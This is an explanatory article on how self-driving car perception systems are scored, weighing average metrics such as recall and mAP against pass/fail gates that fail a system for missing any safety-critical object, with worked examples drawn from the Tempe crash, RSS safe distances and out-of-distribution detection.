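# Full detection of safety-critical objects as a pass/fail test for self-driving perception

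## How vehicle perception is scored, and what a pass/fail gate adds

A self-driving car's perception system uses cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) to continuously detect the vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and debris around it. Developers usually score perception with averages, such as the share of all objects in a set of recordings that the system detected. Some evaluators add a gate, which is a test that a system must pass before release or approval, whatever its other scores. A system fails a full-detection gate if it misses even one critical object, meaning an object that could lead to a collision if undetected.

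Passing means that the system detected every safety-critical object in the test's recordings or track runs. It does not establish that the system never misses one on the road, although people can use "100 percent detection" to mean either.

### From sensor data to the brakes

*Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2022) describes the typical design, in which an object detector processes the sensor data and passes its output to a planner, which chooses the vehicle's trajectory. Many systems put a tracker between the two. The tracker links detections from successive frames (single images or sensor scans) into one object with a history and a speed, which the software uses to predict where the object will go. The car brakes if the predicted path crosses its own.

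A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows this chain in detail. A Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software struck a woman pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before impact from the vehicle's data.

The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. At 5.2 seconds, it used lidar data to relabel her "other", meaning an unknown object. The label then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" before becoming "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds. Each change erased her tracking history, so the software alternated between predicting that she would stay still and that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. Neither prediction put her in front of the car. The software did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before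 impact. By then, avoiding her required braking harder than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared. The software delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do for fear of false alarms, and began slowing the car gradually 0.2 seconds before impact.

Whether the perception system missed the pedestrian depends on how detection is scored. The sensors picked up an object 5.6 seconds before impact, so the system would get credit for an early detection if it only had to report that something was there. If it also had to report the right class, it would score a complete miss, because the software never classified her as a pedestrian. No test of detection alone would have measured the one-second hold on braking.

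### Driver assistance and driverless cars

The SUV in Tempe had two systems that could brake for a pedestrian. Volvo's automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes when a collision is imminent and otherwise leaves the driving to a person. Uber's software did all the driving, and engaging it switched off Volvo's AEB. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements. According to the NTSB, AEB avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it is evidence about the braking logic but gives little indication of how often AEB fails to detect a pedestrian in the dark.

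*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), an account of how the robotaxi company Waymo approves releases, defines driverless cars by the absence of a "fallback ready user", a person ready to take over. If AEB misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver may still brake, but a driverless car has only its remaining sensors and software. Uber's test car was an intermediate case, with an operator whose job was to intervene but who looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash.

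Evidence about pass/fail gates comes from both driver assistance and automated driving. FMVSS 127 is a driver-assistance standard. It is the US federal rule that requires automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new light vehicles, and it tests whether the car makes contact. Most research on perception scores is aimed at automated driving. A miss rate that is tolerable with a driver at the wheel may be far too high without one.

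### Hits, misses and phantom detections

A detector outputs boxes, each with a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The developer sets a confidence threshold, and the system treats only boxes that score above it as real objects. Evaluators then compare those boxes with the ground truth, the human-checked record of which objects were really there. Hoss (2023), in *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections*, spells out the three possible results:

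- a hit (true positive, TP) is a reported object that matches a real one;
- a miss (false negative, FN) is a real object that no report matches;
- a phantom detection (false positive, FP) is a reported object that matches nothing real.

Nobody counts correct silences, because any scene contains infinitely many places where a detector rightly reports nothing.

Much depends on the word "matches". The common rule measures box overlap, or intersection over union (IoU):

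$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both boxes cover}}{\text{area that at least one box covers}}$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. For three-dimensional boxes, volume replaces area. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, count a detected car as correct if the IoU is at least 0.5.

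Suppose a pedestrian's true box is 60 cm wide, and the detector reports a box of the same size 24 cm to one side. The boxes share 36 cm of width and together span 84 cm, so the IoU is 36/84, or 0.43. Under a 0.5 rule, the evaluator counts a miss and a false detection, even though the planner received nearly the right position. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) notes that the driving benchmark KITTI matches boxes by overlap, whereas nuScenes matches them by distance. The nuScenes tracking task allows up to 2 metres between box centres, so the shifted pedestrian counts as a hit. So does a pedestrian reported 1.9 metres off, which could be the difference between the lane and the pavement.

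Bansal, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Ranked Recall*, propose a third rule for collision avoidance, which divides the shared area by the area of the real box alone. They reason that the car is safe as long as the reported obstacle covers the real one, even if a single box covers two pedestrians. This rule is too generous on its own because one enormous box would cover everything. A claim of "no misses" is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the matching rule.

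### Precision and recall in one street scene

Two ratios summarise the counts. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the system detects:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Bansal and colleagues illustrate recall with a photograph from a car's front camera. It shows four vehicles: a car directly ahead, an oncoming truck, and two cars farther down the road. A detector that finds two of the four has a recall of 0.5, whichever two they are.

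The scene can also illustrate precision, using invented confidence scores. The detector outputs six boxes: the car ahead (0.9), the truck (0.8), a shadow (0.6), one distant car (0.5), a signboard (0.3) and the other distant car (0.2). The shadow and the signboard are phantom detections if their scores clear the threshold.

| Confidence threshold | Hits | Misses | Phantom detections | Precision | Recall |
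|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.40 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Every row uses the same detector. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 gives full recall on these four vehicles but also produces two false detections.

Switching to a larger model also often reduces missed objects but adds false detections. *RAMS* (2026) reports tests of three small detectors, built for low-power onboard computers, on pedestrians and cyclists in KITTI images. Recall rose from 24.2 percent with the smallest to 59.0 percent with the largest, while precision fell from 61.9 to 33.7 percent. We can infer little from detectors this small about the recall and precision a driverless car reaches, but this trade-off is typical.

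Benchmarks avoid choosing a threshold by averaging over many. Average precision (AP) steps through the thresholds from strict to lenient and weights the precision at each step by the recall gained there:

$$AP = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

Here $R_n$ and $P_n$ are recall and precision at the $n$-th threshold. For the street scene the sum is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.67, or about 0.85. Mean average precision (mAP), the usual headline score, is the mean of AP over the $K$ object classes:

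$$mAP = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} AP_k$$

Some benchmarks also average over a range of overlap limits, commonly from 0.50 to 0.95.

A car, however, drives with whatever threshold its developer has set. The scene's AP is 0.85 whether the car uses a threshold of 0.70 and misses two vehicles or a threshold of 0.10 and misses none. *ROD-Dataset* (2026), a benchmark for devices that warn pedestrians of obstacles, fixes the threshold at 0.25 so that the six detectors it tests can be compared, and treats the resulting recall as one point on a trade-off. A gate on misses also has to fix the threshold, because otherwise a developer could pass it with a very low threshold and release the car with a higher one.

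### What separates a gate from a score

With a score, strength in one place can offset weakness in another. With a gate it cannot. If $s_i$ are results on separate tests and $w_i$ their weights, the two rules for passing are:

$$\text{score: } \sum_i w_i s_i \geq s_{\min} \qquad\qquad \text{gate: } FN_{\text{critical}} = 0$$

A system can satisfy the rule on the left with a terrible result on one test if its other results make up for it. The rule on the right doesn't let good results offset a bad one. In the simplest version that Hoss mentions, a system fails if it misses any object or reports one that isn't there (a phantom detection). A full-detection gate ignores phantom detections and fails a system only for missing a critical object, often one inside a critical zone around the vehicle.

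Many real schemes mix the two rules. Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards new cars up to five stars, requires a minimum score in each of four stages. Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment* (2026) calls this the "worst score principle". Within a stage, though, points can offset one another. The Luxembourg motoring magazine Autotouring reports that the BMW iX3 earned 86 percent for crash protection, above the five-star minimum of 80, even though it scored only 64 percent for protecting pedestrians and cyclists, with 17 percent for the pelvis. Other points in the stage could make up for these low scores because the minimum applied only to the stage as a whole.

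*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) reserves absolute pass/fail rules for situations in which success is always reasonable to expect. If every other road user behaves reasonably, no collision is acceptable, and a single one fails the entire system. If someone else behaves unreasonably, even a good system may be unable to avoid a crash, so Myers and Saigol grade the severity of the outcomes and judge the rate over many scenarios. The same logic applies to detection. When a truck hides a cyclist from the car's cameras, the system might still report the cyclist by continuing an earlier track or by using radar beams that pass under the truck, as Hoss points out, so the evaluator has to decide whether to expect a detection. A gate that required a detection no system could make would fail every system.

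Pass/fail gates are far from universal among developers. Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria for a Waymo release, which senior staff weigh together. Two of the criteria have minimum passing scores for groups of scenarios, but Favarò and colleagues state that none formally dominates the others. They also report that a single event can still block a deployment, and that this has happened.

### Every frame, every encounter or every scenario

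Full recall means recall of 100 percent on a stated set of critical objects. What it requires depends heavily on what the evaluator counts.

The strictest version of the gate requires a detector to find the object in every frame. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, tested a lidar detector on 1,479 frames from uncrowded scenes with a car ahead, and it missed that car in 5.2 percent of them. In their example, a vehicle approaches a stopped car from an initial speed of 40 km/h, which takes up to 55 frames at ten frames a second. If misses were independent, the detector would pass an every-frame gate on only about 5 percent of 55-frame approaches (0.948 to the power of 55). What the gate checks also depends on the sampling rate. The nuScenes evaluation, for example, scores two frames a second although its lidar records twenty, so it doesn't count misses in between.

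Most of those failures would be harmless. Salay and colleagues work out how many misses it takes to cause a crash within one encounter, which is the whole period in which an object is relevant to the vehicle. Their tracker keeps tracking an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. In the worst case, five further frames without braking make the collision unavoidable. The detector must therefore miss the stopped car at least 14 times before a crash can follow, so two or three scattered misses have no effect.

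Salay and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of independence is the weak point here, because a detector that misses an unusual-looking car once will probably keep missing it. Patel and Jung also warn that frames from one continuous recording are not independent. A frame recall of 95 percent could mean that every car is missed in some frames or, much worse, that one car in twenty is never detected at all. Counting frames cannot distinguish these cases, but counting encounters can, provided there is also a deadline for detection. Without a deadline, the software in Tempe would get credit for placing the woman in the car's path 1.2 seconds before the car hit her.

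A claim about every test scenario covers only the situations that somebody wrote down. Myers and Saigol distinguish a logical scenario, in which quantities such as a pedestrian's speed may vary within a range, from a concrete scenario, which fixes every value. Testers can run only concrete scenarios, so passing every test with a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h is direct evidence about that speed, and any conclusion about 7 km/h is an inference. Testers also often judge a scenario by what the car does, so a system can pass after missing the pedestrian in many frames, as long as it brakes in time. It can also detect the pedestrian in every frame and still fail because it brakes too late.

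## Why a good average score can hide a dangerous miss

### A missed cyclist

*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025; first presented in 2020) works through one frame from the KITTI recordings. The detector finds five of the frame's nine labelled road users and reports nothing that isn't there, so its precision is 100 percent and its recall is 56 percent. Two of the four it misses, one of them a cyclist, are on course to come dangerously close to the car. The paper gives the frame a safety score of zero.

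The score from Volk and colleagues starts from counts of hits, misses and false detections, combined with how well the boxes overlap. The evaluator then predicts where the car and every object will be over the time the car needs to brake, plus ten percent. A missed object is critical if it would come closer than a minimum safe distance within that time. The worst such miss sets a factor that multiplies the frame's score: 0.9 if the collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 if it risks minor injury, 0.5 for serious injury, and 0 if it would probably kill someone. The cyclist falls into the last class. Volk and colleagues had raised the recorded speeds so that a collision would follow, so the frame is an illustration, not a real near miss.

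A recall of 56 percent was low, but recall doesn't depend on which objects the detector missed. A detector that missed four parked cars would have the same recall.

The zero applies to a single frame, and a recording with a few such frames can still end with a respectable score. Volk and colleagues tested three image detectors, published between 2015 and 2018, on KITTI recordings:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | mAP | Safety score |
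|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| RRC | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Faster R-CNN is well ahead of YOLOv3 on mAP but slightly behind it on safety. Volk and colleagues take its low safety score as a sign that it missed objects on a collision course or located them badly. That may be so, but phantom detections also lower the score. Half of it, before the factors apply, is a measure called MODA:

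$$\text{MODA} = 1 - \frac{\text{misses} + \text{phantom detections}}{\text{real objects}}$$

The precision and recall in the table imply a MODA of about 0.61 for RRC and 0.20 for Faster R-CNN. This difference could account for about 0.2 of the 0.23 gap between their safety scores, even if both detectors missed the same critical objects.

### Weighting objects by danger

Ceccarelli and Montecchi use weights instead of a veto. They give each object a criticality between 0 and 1, built from its distance to the car ($\kappa_d$), how close to the car its path will pass ($\kappa_r$), and how soon it will get there ($\kappa_t$). Each value falls from 1 to 0 as the distance or time approaches a limit that the evaluator chooses. The three combine as

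$$\kappa = 1 - (1-\kappa_d)(1-\kappa_r)(1-\kappa_t)$$

so one high value is enough to make an object critical. Safety-weighted recall is then

$$R_S = \frac{\sum_{\text{hits}} \kappa'}{\sum_{\text{hits}} \kappa + \sum_{\text{misses}} \kappa}$$

where $\kappa$ uses the object's true position and speed and $\kappa'$ uses the detector's estimates. In one nuScenes scene, a detector missed a car very close to the vehicle, with a criticality of 0.98. That miss counts almost fully, while missed cars far away and heading elsewhere count for nothing.

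Safety-weighted recall is still an average. Suppose a detector misses that car but finds nineteen others and estimates their criticality correctly. Ordinary recall is 0.95. If the nineteen have a criticality of 0.2 each, safety-weighted recall is 3.8/4.78, or 0.79. In denser traffic, with a criticality of 0.5 each, it is 9.5/10.48, or 0.91. The same miss lowers the score less because the other cars are more critical.

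Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested nine detectors on 150 20-second nuScenes sequences, for cars only. They ranked the detectors by ordinary AP and by a version built from the weighted measures, using 1,500 combinations of the three limits. When a hit required the box centres to be within 0.5 metres of each other, the two rankings differed in 567 of the 1,500 combinations. When the allowed distance was 4 metres, they differed in 1,425. The detector with the best ordinary AP, REG1.6, ranked below SSNREG on the weighted version in all four combinations they print.

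Those four settings had some of the largest changes, and the two detectors were never more than 0.005 apart on AP, so a small change was enough to reverse their ranking. All nine detectors scored higher on the weighted measure than on ordinary AP in these settings, since nearby cars are easier to detect. The study is good evidence that you cannot tell from AP which of two similar detectors is better at finding dangerous cars, but weak evidence that a detector with a high AP is dangerous. Its detectors are also several years old now.

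*EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025), from the same university group as Volk, scores object and lane detection together. Missing a car in the next lane matters less if the vehicle has located its own lane correctly, and more if it has mistakenly placed that lane through the missed car. The paper used 159 scenarios (4,995 frames) from the DeepAccident dataset, each involving a collision between the vehicle and another. The mean F1 score for objects (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) was 0.974, but the combined safety score averaged 0.552 and fell as low as 0.012.

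In one scenario, the detector misses a car approaching a junction from the left. F1 stays between 0.76 and 0.93 as the two vehicles close in, while the safety score for objects drops from 0.74 to 0.04. This is a much clearer case of a good average hiding a dangerous miss than the KITTI frame. However, Gamerdinger and colleagues used a statistical model of a lidar, which they could set to miss objects, instead of a real detector, so the results show how the scores respond to a dangerous miss but not how often real systems make one.

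Their object score comes close to a veto without being one:

$$S_{obj} = 1 - \frac{16w_0 + 4w_1 + \sum_{i\geq 2} w_i}{16c_0 + 4c_1 + \sum_{i\geq 2} c_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is an object's criticality, and $w_i$ is the criticality of a missed object times the severity of hitting it. The worst miss counts sixteen times and the next worst four times, while detected objects add only to the denominator. Suppose eleven pedestrians are crossing just ahead, all with a criticality of 1, and the detector finds ten. If hitting the eleventh would probably be fatal (severity 0.9), the score is 1 − 14.4/29, or 0.50. On Gamerdinger and colleagues' scale for their final score, 0.50 means "bad, low probability of minor injuries". Under the older metric, the frame would score zero.

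### The case for a veto

A car that detects ten of eleven pedestrians can still hit the eleventh, because missing one person near its path may keep it from slowing. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a study of printed patterns that hide people from detectors, uses this argument to justify its measure, which records only whether an image contains any pedestrian who goes completely undetected. The argument is much stronger for a miss that lasts. Scattered missed frames did no harm in the stopped-car example of Salay and colleagues, so the argument supports failing a system for a missed encounter better than failing it for a missed frame.

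Average scores also shape incentives, since developers tend to improve whatever the benchmark averages. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) constructs one detector that finds only half the objects but makes no false reports, and another that finds most objects but makes many false reports. Both have an AP of 0.5, so a developer trying to raise AP has no reason to prefer either. *Beyond mAP* (2022), which studies detectors that also outline each object, shows that adding low-confidence phantom detections can raise AP, and argues that some designs have benefited from this by accident. AP counts these detections even if the car would discard them for falling below its confidence threshold.

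A pass/fail test with a fixed threshold gives developers a reason to work on the critical objects that the system still misses. If developers are judged by an average score, they can neglect those objects.

A pass/fail test is also easy to audit. The reviewer needs a list of missed critical objects, and the system passes if the list is empty. When *Safe Perception* (2022) examined the objects that its lidar detector still missed at a low confidence threshold, most were hidden behind others and of little concern, but one was a clearly visible cyclist.

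Weighted scores are harder to check because they depend on many choices, and different scores can disagree. In *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024) compared the criticality weights with PKL, which measures how much detection errors change a planner's chosen path. Deleting nearby cars from a detector's output made both measures worse on average, but the correlation between them on 894 unaltered samples was only 0.21. In one scene, deleting the closest car cut safety-weighted recall from 0.998 to 0.720 but slightly improved the PKL score. The researchers recommend using both measures together.

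A pass/fail test avoids disagreement about weights only after someone has decided which objects are critical and what counts as detecting them. These decisions take as much judgement as choosing weights, but a reviewer can at least read them in advance.

### The case for a finite cost

The main objection to a pass/fail test is that a miss does large but finite harm, which evaluators should weigh against the downsides of preventing it. Czarnecki and Salay (2019) take a similar approach in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, where their requirements limit how uncertain perception may be in each driving situation so that the crash risk stays reasonable.

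*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures a miss by how hard the car would have to brake and a phantom detection by how much speed the car would lose. One phantom in its nuScenes data stayed about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. Under an absolute veto on misses, any number of such phantoms would be acceptable to avoid a single miss. Ceccarelli and Montecchi found that precision typically fell to zero when they required a safety-weighted recall of 1. When they required only 0.9, weighted precision stayed above 0.8 in some settings.

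A pass/fail test discards information, because a system with one miss and a system with five hundred both fail. This matters less if the test is used alongside a weighted score, which can rank the systems that pass and track the progress of those that don't. *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems* (2020), by Cheng of the car-parts supplier DENSO, combines the two approaches. It allows no misses in a critical area near the vehicle and requires only reasonable performance outside it. Inside the area, developers may reduce false detections as long as they don't lose any real ones.

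Adding a score only partly answers the objection about phantom detections, because inside Cheng's critical area a developer may still accept any number of them to avoid one miss. An evaluator could limit phantom detections or needless braking with a second pass/fail test, but choosing the limit would still require weighing them against misses. The veto is easiest to defend when the critical area is small enough that a system can detect every object in it without frequently braking for phantoms.

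### Who demands full recall in writing

Few people require full detection. Cheng's specification has the clearest wording, "Demonstrate no false negative in critical area", and also requires each predicted box to be accurate enough for the planner's safety buffer to absorb the error. But Cheng offers it as a sample, and the demonstration uses the same data the network was trained on. Passing would be little evidence of how the network performs in new scenes, let alone on the road. Cheng also limits the requirement to automated driving. In driver assistance, Cheng considers misses less critical because the driver is in control. Cheng treats phantom detections there as a safety problem because sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision.

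*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* goes much further, claiming that multiple regulations follow a "zero-tolerance policy" on missed pedestrians. Its evidence is thin. It quotes FMVSS 127 as requiring "a 100% pass rate", but its footnote links to the website of AB Dynamics, a maker of test equipment, not to the regulation. It also names Euro NCAP and United Nations rules but links only to the organisations' home pages. In any case, FMVSS 127 tests whether the car makes contact, which is a requirement for the whole vehicle, not for the detector's recall.

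Spence, in slides for the International Telecommunication Union, quotes a rule that vehicles shall not cause "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" accidents with injuries or deaths. The rule is therefore not absolute, and it too is a duty on the vehicle.

Many written requirements for perception allow some misses. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a published safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, allows the detector to miss up to 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres. It also requires that in 99 percent of five-image sequences, no pedestrian within 80 metres goes undetected in more than one image. The limit on phantom detections looks tighter, at 0.1 percent per image, which fits Cheng's point about driver assistance. Lala (2022) sets a far stricter but still nonzero maximum miss rate of 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ in difficult conditions such as city traffic or snow. *Relating System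 Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives the permitted miss probability per image from a safety target for the whole system.

Developers and standards also tend to describe safety in terms of risk. Favarò and colleagues call Waymo's release decision "at its core, a risk assessment process", and Waymo's *safe to deploy* (2025) says the aim is to keep the remaining risk in line with targets set in advance. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), which draws on the vehicle safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, treats perception failures as risks to identify and reduce.

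Full recall is therefore an unusual requirement, and the evidence here does not support presenting it as a general rule. Some developers may still apply it internally. According to *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), experts in practice set perception requirements conservatively, based largely on experience.

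## Choosing which objects must never be missed

A full-detection test needs a definition of a critical object that two reviewers would apply in the same way. Most definitions combine a list of object classes with a critical zone around the vehicle. A system can miss any object outside the list or the zone and still pass.

### Class lists

Pedestrians and cyclists usually head the list because they have no bodywork to protect them, and an impact that dents a car can kill a person on foot. *Determining Spatial Relevancy of Objects for Improved Development of Multi-Object Tracking* (Hammod, 2023), a dissertation that uses data from the self-driving company Argo AI, ranks objects partly by how severe a collision with them would be. Hammod simulates the collision that each object could have with the car, then assigns one of four severity levels based on the object's class and the relative speed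 at impact.

Testing each class separately also prevents good results on common objects from hiding failures on rare ones. In Hammod's recordings from Miami and Austin, the system under test classified 98 percent of vehicles correctly, but only 81 percent of cyclists and 65 percent of motorcyclists. Because vehicles dominate the recordings, an overall figure would have been close to the one for vehicles.

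The definition of a class can exclude objects that belong in it. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the software in the Tempe crash could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk, and the woman was crossing elsewhere. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". A pass/fail test on pedestrians would have exposed this only if it included people crossing away from crosswalks.

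### Objects that fit no class

Roads also contain ladders, mattresses, deer and other things that few lists of safety-critical objects include. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (Nekrasov, Burdorf et al., 2025) cites an estimate by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety that debris contributed to more than 50,000 crashes and 125 deaths a year in the United States between 2011 and 2014.

Driverless cars hit unusual objects too. In May 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles because it could let them collide with chains and gates, according to NHTSA (2025), the US road safety regulator. CBS News' *Waymo recalls roughly 1,200 self-driving vehicles* counts 16 reported collisions. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* that a software release in November 2024 made such collisions much less likely. A car can hit a chain because it failed to detect it or because it planned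 badly after detecting it, so the 16 collisions can't all be assumed to be detection failures.

A conventional detector can only label an object as one of the classes it was trained on. Nekrasov and colleagues found that the models they tested tended to label unexpected objects as familiar ones with high confidence. Ordinary benchmarks rarely show this because they tend to group such objects as "other object" and leave them out of the score.

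One remedy is to ignore an object's class when scoring detections. Bansal and colleagues count a hit whenever the system reports an obstacle in the right place, even if it gets the class wrong. They reason that a car should avoid hitting anything in its path, and that the evaluator can assume the worst about how an unknown object might move. But this scoring rule doesn't add objects to the test. Theirs covered only pedestrians, cycles, vehicles and road signs, so missing a ladder would not have lowered the score.

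Researchers are also building detectors that find unknown objects by scoring how little each lidar point resembles any known class. LIDO, the method in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto, 2026), learns what typical points of each known class look like and flags points that fit none of the classes. It needs no examples of unknown objects in training.

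In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) tested LIDO and several other methods on recordings of scenes with objects such as ladders, office chairs and shopping carts, made in clear weather, at night, and in rain and snow. At the threshold where LIDO found 95 percent of the points on unknown objects, it also flagged 33 percent of the points on known things, the lowest share of any method tested. The method with the highest average precision had to flag every point on known things to reach 95 percent. Adding cameras to the lidar did not consistently help.

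The 33 percent figure somewhat overstates the problem for collision avoidance. Known things include cars and buildings, which the vehicle must avoid anyway, so mistaking them for unknown obstacles does little harm. Mistaking bare road for an obstacle, however, would make the car brake unnecessarily.

*Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a much lower false-positive rate than the DriveOSS result. On the STU test set from Nekrasov and colleagues, its method wrongly flagged 3.3 percent of known points as unknown while finding 95 percent of the unknown ones. The method trains on artificial unknown objects, made by distorting the shapes in real scans. Part of the gap may come from easier conditions, because STU contains only clear daytime scenes.

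The same method recovered only 26 percent of the unknown objects in STU as whole objects. Both results can hold because large, nearby objects return most of the points. Suppose a chair close to the car returns 342 points and three bricks farther away return six each. A detector that finds only the chair has found 95 percent of the points but only one of the four objects. The object score also depends on how well the detected points match the object's true outline, so the system probably detected parts of some objects that it failed to recover. A pass/fail test should still count objects, because the car could hit a brick it missed even if it detected every point on the chair.

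Both benchmarks have gaps. STU's evaluation covers only objects within 50 metres that return at least about five lidar points, and it leaves out unusual situations such as vehicle collisions. Both kinds of test could therefore miss an overturned truck, which belongs to a known class but looks nothing like the upright trucks in the training data. On current results, a gate that required full recall on unknown objects would have to allow a great many false detections.

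### Time to collision and the RSS distance

After choosing the classes, the evaluator has to decide where and when an object counts. A common starting point is time to collision (TTC), the gap to the object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing:

$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_r - v_f}$$

Here $d$ is the gap, $v_r$ the speed of the car behind and $v_f$ the speed of the object ahead. A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) 40 metres behind a stopped truck has a TTC of 2.9 seconds, so the truck is critical if the evaluator's limit is 4 seconds.

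Time-to-collision (TTC) fails when two cars travel at the same speed. If one follows the other at 50 km/h with 5 metres between them, the gap isn't closing, so TTC is infinite and the car in front never counts as critical. Yet if the car in front braked hard, the car behind would hit it.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, deal with this case through Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that they developed at the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye. RSS requires a gap large enough to survive a bad but plausible sequence of events. The car in front brakes at up to a set limit, $b_f$. The car behind accelerates at up to $a_r$ during its response time $\rho$, and only then brakes, at a rate of at least $b_r$. By the end of the response time, its speed may have risen to $v_\rho = v_r + a_r\rho$. The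 minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{v_r + v_\rho}{2}\,\rho + \frac{v_\rho^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

The first term is the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the second is its braking distance. The last term is the distance the front car covers while stopping. A negative result counts as zero.

For a stationary obstacle, $v_f$ is zero and the last term disappears. Take a car at 50 km/h with a response time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² during the response, and braking of 6 m/s². Its speed at the end of the response is 13.9 + 2 × 0.5, or 14.9 metres per second, so the safe distance is

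$$d_{\min} = \frac{13.9 + 14.9}{2} \times 0.5 + \frac{14.9^2}{2 \times 6} \approx 7.2 + 18.5 \approx 26 \text{ m}$$

The half second has to cover detecting the obstacle as well as starting to brake. The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Situation | Minimum safe distance |
|---|---|
| 50 km/h, stationary obstacle, braking at 6 m/s² | 26 m |
| Same, but braking at only 4 m/s² | 35 m |
| 100 km/h, stationary obstacle, braking at 6 m/s² | 83 m |
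| 50 km/h, car ahead also at 50 km/h and braking at up to 8 m/s² | 14 m |

At 100 km/h, the stopping distance is well beyond the 50-metre limit of the STU evaluation. With these braking and response values, a car can stop within 50 metres only at speeds up to about 75 km/h.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that responds properly whenever the gap becomes too small will never rear-end the car in front, as long as that car doesn't reverse or exceed the braking limit $b_f$. A very high $b_f$ protects against almost any driver but makes the car extremely defensive. If $b_f$ were infinite, the car would have to treat all moving traffic ahead as stationary.

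RSS is a model for deciding how to drive, and the proof doesn't cover how well a detector works. But a car can't keep a safe distance from an object it hasn't detected, so evaluators can use the same distance to define a critical zone, as Volk and colleagues do in their safety score.

### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every position that an object could occupy at a given moment. Bansal and colleagues use reachable sets in Risk Ranked Recall, which measures recall separately for three groups:

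- imminent objects, which would collide with the car if both kept their present speed and heading;
- potential objects, which could collide with it if either or both changed speed or direction as sharply as the model allows;
- all other objects.

They look only as far ahead as the car needs to stop:

$$\text{time to stop} = \frac{v + a\,l}{a} + l$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $a$ the maximum acceleration or braking (7.5 m/s²) and $l$ the computing delay (0.1 seconds). At 50 km/h this gives about 2.05 seconds. For each moment $t$ in that period, the method draws one circle around the point the car would reach at constant velocity and another around the point the object would reach. Each circle has a radius of $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$, which grows to about 16 metres by the end. If the circles come close enough for the car and the object to touch, the object counts as a potential collision.

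These circles are much larger than realistic movement requires. The same acceleration limit applies to every object, so the circle around a standing pedestrian includes places she could reach only by accelerating to 55 km/h in two seconds.

Even so, few objects qualified. In 24 front-camera sequences from the Waymo Open Dataset, Bansal and colleagues ranked 952 of 27,973 labelled objects, or 3.4 percent, as potential collisions. They analysed every frame separately, so a single car may account for many of the 952. Because no object was an imminent risk, a test limited to imminent risks would have passed any detector on this data, even one that reported nothing. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such tests need synthetic scenes that contain dangerous situations.

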